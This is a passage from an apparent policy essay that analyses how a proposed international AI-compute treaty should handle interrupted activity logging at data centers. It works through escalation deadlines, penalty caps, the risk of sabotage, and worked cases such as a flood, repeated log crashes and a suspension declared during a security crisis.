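| Reduced compute | 24 hours | The party switches off half the site's chips | Automatic, unless both governments waive it |
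| Halt | 48 hours | The party switches off the rest until the log works | Automatic, unless both governments waive it |
| Suspension of benefits | After a refusal or a proven lie | Other parties cut off chip exports or shared computing | Governments |

If the party obeys, the site can perform 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed on the first day and 1.7 × 10^23 at half speed on the second. The total is about half the MIRI draft's upper limit, so a run that started from zero couldn't reach it, but one already close to it could. The charge for missing hours also applies. The 120-day penalty would come later, and only if inspectors showed that the signed explanation was false.

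An honest operator can stop the escalation at any point by restoring the log and producing whatever records survive. If it can't repair the log, it can still admit inspectors and switch off chips. Refusing has far fewer innocent explanations than a broken disk, and the meters will show whether the chips are still running. As the response escalates, outsiders can therefore judge the operator more by its choices and less by an ambiguous fault.

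Deadlines have to be shorter for larger sites. With 100,000 chips, each step would come ten times sooner, so the party would have to sign an explanation within 36 minutes and switch off half its chips after less than two and a half hours. Inspectors could hardly finish examining the equipment before the halt unless they lived on site, so a treaty has to require sites of that size to stop their chips before the investigation.

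Withdrawing benefits can serve as the last penalty only if the treaty provides some. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure to attract them, and applying sanctions or visa bans where those incentives fail. That should work fairly well against a small country that relies on imported chips. The United States and China have less to lose from exclusion, and in the MIRI draft they would lead the coalition that imposes the penalties.

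### Automatic steps or political decisions

Automatic steps are fast and make the threat more credible, because a government that decides each case separately may be tempted to overlook a violation during a trade negotiation or before an election. Political decisions allow for circumstances the drafters didn't foresee, such as a flood that cuts off the inspectors along with the log. But each side can suspect the other of using its discretion for unrelated purposes.

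Some judgements are political no matter who makes them. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two figures reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept rather than a seismologist's calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

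An AI treaty can't avoid such a bargain, but governments can settle it before the first outage. They would negotiate the ladder's 6, 24 and 48-hour limits once, and the limits would then apply automatically. A step could be waived only if both sides agreed, which keeps some flexibility without letting either side block a step alone. The final step should remain a political decision, because cutting off a major power could end the treaty, and governments must judge whether that is worth it.

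### "No log, no computing" and sabotage

The simplest automatic rule would require chips to stop whenever logging stops. A party that obeyed it would gain no hidden computation from an outage, so the cause of the outage would hardly matter. But at $2 per chip-hour, an honest operator with 10,000 chips would lose $480,000 for each day of shutdown, and the shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on the models it runs.

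The rule would also give a hostile government a new way to shut down a rival's data center. It could cut a cable or hack the small computer that signs the checkpoints, and the rival would have to switch off its own chips. It would not have to attack the chips directly, which have strong protection. The hostile government could also be the one that receives the checkpoints and announces that they have stopped.

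Drafters can reduce this danger by basing the rule on whether activity is recorded, rather than whether the records are delivered. A tap with a battery and memory, like the one in the recovery example, would keep storing hashes after somebody cut the cable. At the 10,000-chip site, the chips could keep running for up to a day while inspectors came to collect the recordings. The chips would have to stop immediately only if both the main log and the tap failed. To force an immediate stop, an attacker would have to get inside a guarded building and would be more likely to leave traces.

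The deterrence condition also applies to saboteurs, so a large automatic penalty can make sabotage worthwhile. Suppose a rival values an hour of training lost by the victim as much as an hour of its own training, and would forfeit 200 hours if exposed. If a 20-hour outage makes the victim lose 20 hours of training, a chance of exposure above 10% is enough to deter the rival. If the same outage automatically made the victim lose 120 days, or 2,880 hours, the rival would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be exposed. Heavy penalties should therefore depend on something the monitored party did after the outage, such as lying about it or refusing inspectors, because a saboteur can't easily cause that.

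A victim should also be able to recover what it lost. The treaty could make the charge provisional until inspectors have examined the equipment, cancel it if they find signs of an intrusion, and deduct the same amount from the budget of any party they can prove was responsible. The International Law Commission's articles support part of this, since they reduce the reparation owed to a state that contributed to its own injury. But a state could fake a break-in as easily as it could fake a burnt-out power supply, so signs of an intrusion should cancel only the charge, and the unlogged hours should still count toward the running total.

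## Draft treaty terms tried on hard cases

A treaty's deadlines, allowances and penalties apply together, so values that look reasonable separately can still combine badly. Negotiators would also have little published text to copy. The MIRI draft covers inspections, disputes and withdrawal in some detail, but none of its articles deals with interrupted monitoring.

### What the published plans provide

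Scher and colleagues rely on continuous monitoring at every declared site instead of an activity log with checkpoints. A technical body coordinates the monitoring, which uses inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared jobs. Under Article VII, if that body judges that its methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must power off the chips and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

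That is the closest the draft comes to a rule for outages. It doesn't set how quickly the technical body must decide, whether an hour without cameras is enough, or how to treat the hours that nobody watched. It does set several other time limits, which look long beside the speeds assumed earlier:

| Duty in the MIRI draft | Time allowed | What 10,000 chips could perform in that time |
|---|---|---|
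| Admit inspectors to a suspected site, once the council has approved | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Acknowledge another party's concern | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Clarify the matter | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Update the register of chips | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

A state that started a prohibited run on the day it received a complaint could finish the run two days before the five-day deadline for its answer. Scher and colleagues adapted this deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they accept that five may still be too long. No article in the draft sets a specific consequence for a late answer or a missed register update.

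The voting rules are a bigger problem. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, must unanimously approve a challenge inspection, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. If monitoring failed at a Chinese site, China could block the challenge inspection and apparently also the order to power off. These vetoes matter less because routine inspectors should already be at declared sites and both governments would gather their own intelligence.

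The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. But someone still has to show that the development took place, and a gap in the logs can hide the evidence. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes, where negotiators could add rules for outages.

*AI 2040* (also called Plan A), a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, deals more with the collapse of a whole agreement. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which roughly means that each side could destroy the other's computing power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, one of its writers favours letting computing power grow while the deal lasts,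 but wants measures in place beforehand to make that computing power easier to control if the deal breaks down.

*Plan A*, a list of further work, also calls for the capacity to refit data centers so that their chips can run only finished models. Scher and colleagues would allow something similar by limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Such limits are useful because they keep working during a log outage.

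### An example set of terms

The values below are illustrative and don't come from any published draft. They apply to a site with 10,000 chips and a network tap that has its own battery and memory.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would also prohibit any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model, such as one built before the treaty. At the assumed speeds, 10,000 chips would reach that limit in just under seven hours.

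| Term | Example value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion deadline | 1 hour from the tap's number to the arrival of a checkpoint covering the record | Leaves the keeper little time to decide what a record should contain |
| Publication deadline | 1 hour | Limits what a keeper can discard to about an hour of records |
| Grace period | 1 hour | Spares a site that loses a single message |
| Notice of maintenance | 14 days, after which the verifier picks the day | Matches the notice the MIRI draft requires for moving chips |
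| Longest gap | 6 hours | Leaves room for 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the limit on further training |
| Number of gaps | 3 longer than two hours in any 90 days | A fourth suggests a fault that nobody has repaired |
| Missing time | 21.6 hours in any 90 days, however short each gap | Stops a party from relying on many brief interruptions |
| Unlogged computation | 10^23 FLOP in any 90 days, across all the party's sites | Equals a tenth of a prohibited new run |
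| Charge for unlogged time | 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP an hour, cancelled if late records match the tap | Assumes that every chip was training |
| Time to explain | 6 hours from the last checkpoint | Commits the party to an account before it knows what other evidence survived |
| Inspection trigger | 6 hours of silence, a broken cap, or a log that doesn't match the tap or the meters | Needs no vote, so the inspected party can't block it |
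| Halt trigger | Half the chips after 24 hours of silence, the rest after 48 | Keeps a run that starts in the silence to about half the upper limit |

Silence lasts until a checkpoint arrives or inspectors at the site accept one by hand. A party that breaks a cap at a site can't start large jobs there until inspectors have finished. The two governments can jointly waive a halt or the consequences of a broken cap.

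Some values depend heavily on the assumptions. If chips ran at 50% of their rated speed instead of 40%, they would perform 10^23 FLOP in about five and a half hours, so a six-hour gap in the logs could hide a whole prohibited run on an existing model.

The inspection trigger also lets inspectors enter a site but doesn't arrange their travel. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping sites within 12 hours of an international airport, so a team from abroad might not arrive until around the time of the first halt. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work in data centers alongside the staff, which would remove most of the delay.

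### A flood stops transmission for 30 hours

At noon on Monday a river floods and destroys the site's cable and satellite dish. The site has generators, so the chips, the log and the tap keep working. At 18:00 on Tuesday the operator gets a new line running and sends every record.

The operator explained the failure by telephone on Monday afternoon, but the water kept inspectors out. The operator therefore had to switch off half its chips at noon on Tuesday, and they stayed off for six hours. The verifier provisionally counts 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP against the operator for the gap and removes that amount once the records match the tap's hashes.

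The delay still breaks the caps on the longest gap and on missing time. The operator hid nothing and lost no records, yet it has forfeited 30,000 chip-hours, worth $60,000 at $2 each, and can't start a large job until inspectors arrive.

Some doubt remains about the tap because it spent 30 hours in the operator's building while nobody outside received its hashes. Cankaya separates committing to evidence from evaluating it. Evaluation can wait because the verifier samples from records the other side can no longer change, but the flood delayed the commitment too. Cankaya also wouldn't rely on seals and signing keys alone to protect equipment from tampering. The verifier should therefore inspect the tap and re-run a sample of the work before cancelling the charge.

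A later halt would have spared the operator, at some cost in security:

| Half the chips off / all off | Possible hidden computation if the party obeys | Cost of the halt in a 30-hour flood |
|---|---|---|
| 6 / 12 hours | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | $420,000 |
| 24 / 48 hours | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP | $60,000 |
| 36 / 72 hours | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | None |
| 48 / 96 hours | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP | None |

Halts at 36 and 72 hours let the operator keep all its chips running without leaving enough time for a new prohibited run, whereas halts at 48 and 96 hours would let a state complete one while obeying every step. Changing the halts wouldn't undo the breaches of the caps, but both governments could easily agree to waive those after a flood visible by satellite.

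### Three seven-hour faults under heavy use

Now suppose the log crashes three times in one quarter, each time for seven hours on a day when the site has declared a full schedule. The records for those hours cannot be recovered.

The site is within its limits on total hours and number of gaps, having used 21 of its 21.6 hours and all three of its permitted gaps. But each crash lasts longer than the longest permitted gap, and a single crash leaves 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP unlogged, slightly more than the party is allowed to leave unlogged in 90 days. Inspectors can therefore enter during the first crash, an hour before the log recovers. By the end of the quarter, the party has lost 3 × 10^23 FLOP of its training budget.

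The verifier still doesn't know whether the site was cheating, since logs at compliant sites also fail under load. Seven hours is just long enough for the site to break the limit on further training, though that could be a coincidence. If the repaired log passed a load test after the first crash and then crashed two weeks later at half the tested rate, the operator would need to give a better explanation than overload for the second crash.

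Raising the cap on the longest gap to eight hours wouldn't make the site compliant, because the site would still exceed the cap on unlogged computation. Drafters would also have to raise that cap to slightly more than three times its current level. Both the site and a cheater that had used the three gaps for three prohibited runs on existing models would then comply.

The example values are already strict for honest operators. Two four-hour crashes in a quarter leave 1.15 × 10^23 FLOP unlogged, which exceeds the cap of 10^23. The strictness seems defensible because an operator could avoid this with a spare log, but a party with dozens of sites would need very reliable logging to keep them all within a single cap. Drafters might reasonably raise the cap a little with the number of sites, though each increase would also let a cheater hide more computation.

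### Punctual checkpoints from a log that doesn't grow

For three days the keeper publishes a checkpoint every hour, always with the same root. Each checkpoint meets the publication deadline, so the triggers for silence never apply.

Any response depends on the tap. If the tap numbers a batch of traffic at 09:00 and no record under a delivered checkpoint accounts for it by 10:00, the keeper has missed the inclusion deadline and inspectors can enter. For this to work, a long job has to add a record every hour. With only one record per job, the log would go just as long without a new record during a lawful three-day job as during a secret one.

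If the tap shows no traffic either, the site may be idle, or it may be training a model entirely inside the tap's perimeter. A power meter can help tell which. According to Cankaya, the captured evidence can also tie each pass of data through a model to particular hardware and a particular time, so an auditor could look for chips that drew power with no recorded work. Staff could also report hidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programs among its verification methods, and a technician would probably notice if 10,000 supposedly idle chips were running hot.

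The inclusion deadline determines whether an alarm comes in time. If checking takes 12 hours, the example values produce an alarm about 14 hours after a hidden run begins, which leaves 55 hours before 10,000 chips reach the upper limit. With a 24-hour inclusion deadline, 32 hours would remain. With a 72-hour deadline, the run would finish almost 16 hours before the alarm, even though the verifier would have received every hourly checkpoint on time.

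### A dispute over delivery

The verifier holds the 11:00 checkpoint and reports that the noon checkpoint never arrived. The state insists it sent that checkpoint at 11:58. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they don't need to at this stage, because the state has until 13:00 to send it again.

The dispute becomes serious if the verifier keeps reporting that nothing has arrived. The table counts silence from the last checkpoint received, but doesn't specify who decides whether one was received. If the verifier decides alone, a hostile government can obtain an inspection at 17:00 and shut down half the site the next morning just by ignoring the checkpoints it is sent. The operator would lose $240,000 over the following day and $480,000 a day after that. The power to waive a halt would not protect the operator, because the hostile government would have to agree to the waiver.

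The terms therefore need an extra rule on proof of delivery, such as the earlier one in which five institutes receive every checkpoint and at least three must report it missing. Under that rule, if two institutes have the noon checkpoint and three don't, the state has missed the deadline. If the treaty required four reports, the state would have met the deadline, but two friendly institutes could then protect a state that had sent nothing.

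Under either threshold, the two institutes that hold the checkpoint can forward it to the verifier. The verifier then has what it needs within the grace period, and the dispute is about one late message.

### An open suspension during a security crisis

A state announces at noon that it will stop publishing checkpoints. It claims that a rival is preparing an attack and could use the checkpoints to tell which data centers are working.

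The example terms apply whatever the reason for the gap. The announcement counts as the explanation, inspectors may enter from 18:00, and the first halt comes at noon the next day. But the 24 hours are meant for repairs, and here there is nothing to repair. A treaty could require all the chips to stop six hours after an announced suspension. If the state complied, it could perform at most 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP unrecorded, instead of 5.2 × 10^23.

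If the state refuses both the inspection and the halts, no value in the table can stop it. Other governments would have about 63 hours between the refused inspection and the end of a prohibited run with 10,000 chips, or less than one hour with 100,000. They would also have to judge whether the fear of attack was genuine and whether the state was still keeping its log in private.

The MIRI draft would make this case worse. It allows withdrawal but not suspension, and a withdrawing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters during the 12 months' notice. Few governments would do that in a crisis. As a last resort, the draft allows parties to sabotage or bomb AI hardware on "credible evidence" of a violation. Scher and colleagues don't settle whether silence counts as such evidence. If it does, a state that hides its data centers for fear of an attack gives its rival a legal argument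 for launching one.

The danger also grows as the parties build up computing power. According to *additional research for plan a*, Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder", computing power that the deal keeps away from the most dangerous research but that a state could quickly redirect if the deal collapsed. The same piece suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power itself, which should be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, chips that need regular approval from several countries, and data centers in third countries, but include none of these in their draft. A kill switch would work within minutes, but a state that expected an attack would be unlikely to let its rival keep one.

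A special rule for crises might be easier to accept. Before a state stopped publishing its logs, inspectors would disconnect the fast links between its racks of chips and seal the connections. The chips could still run finished models for hospitals or the army. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the suspension would still need a time limit. Without the restriction on the links, even a seven-day suspension would be far too long, since 10,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in three days.
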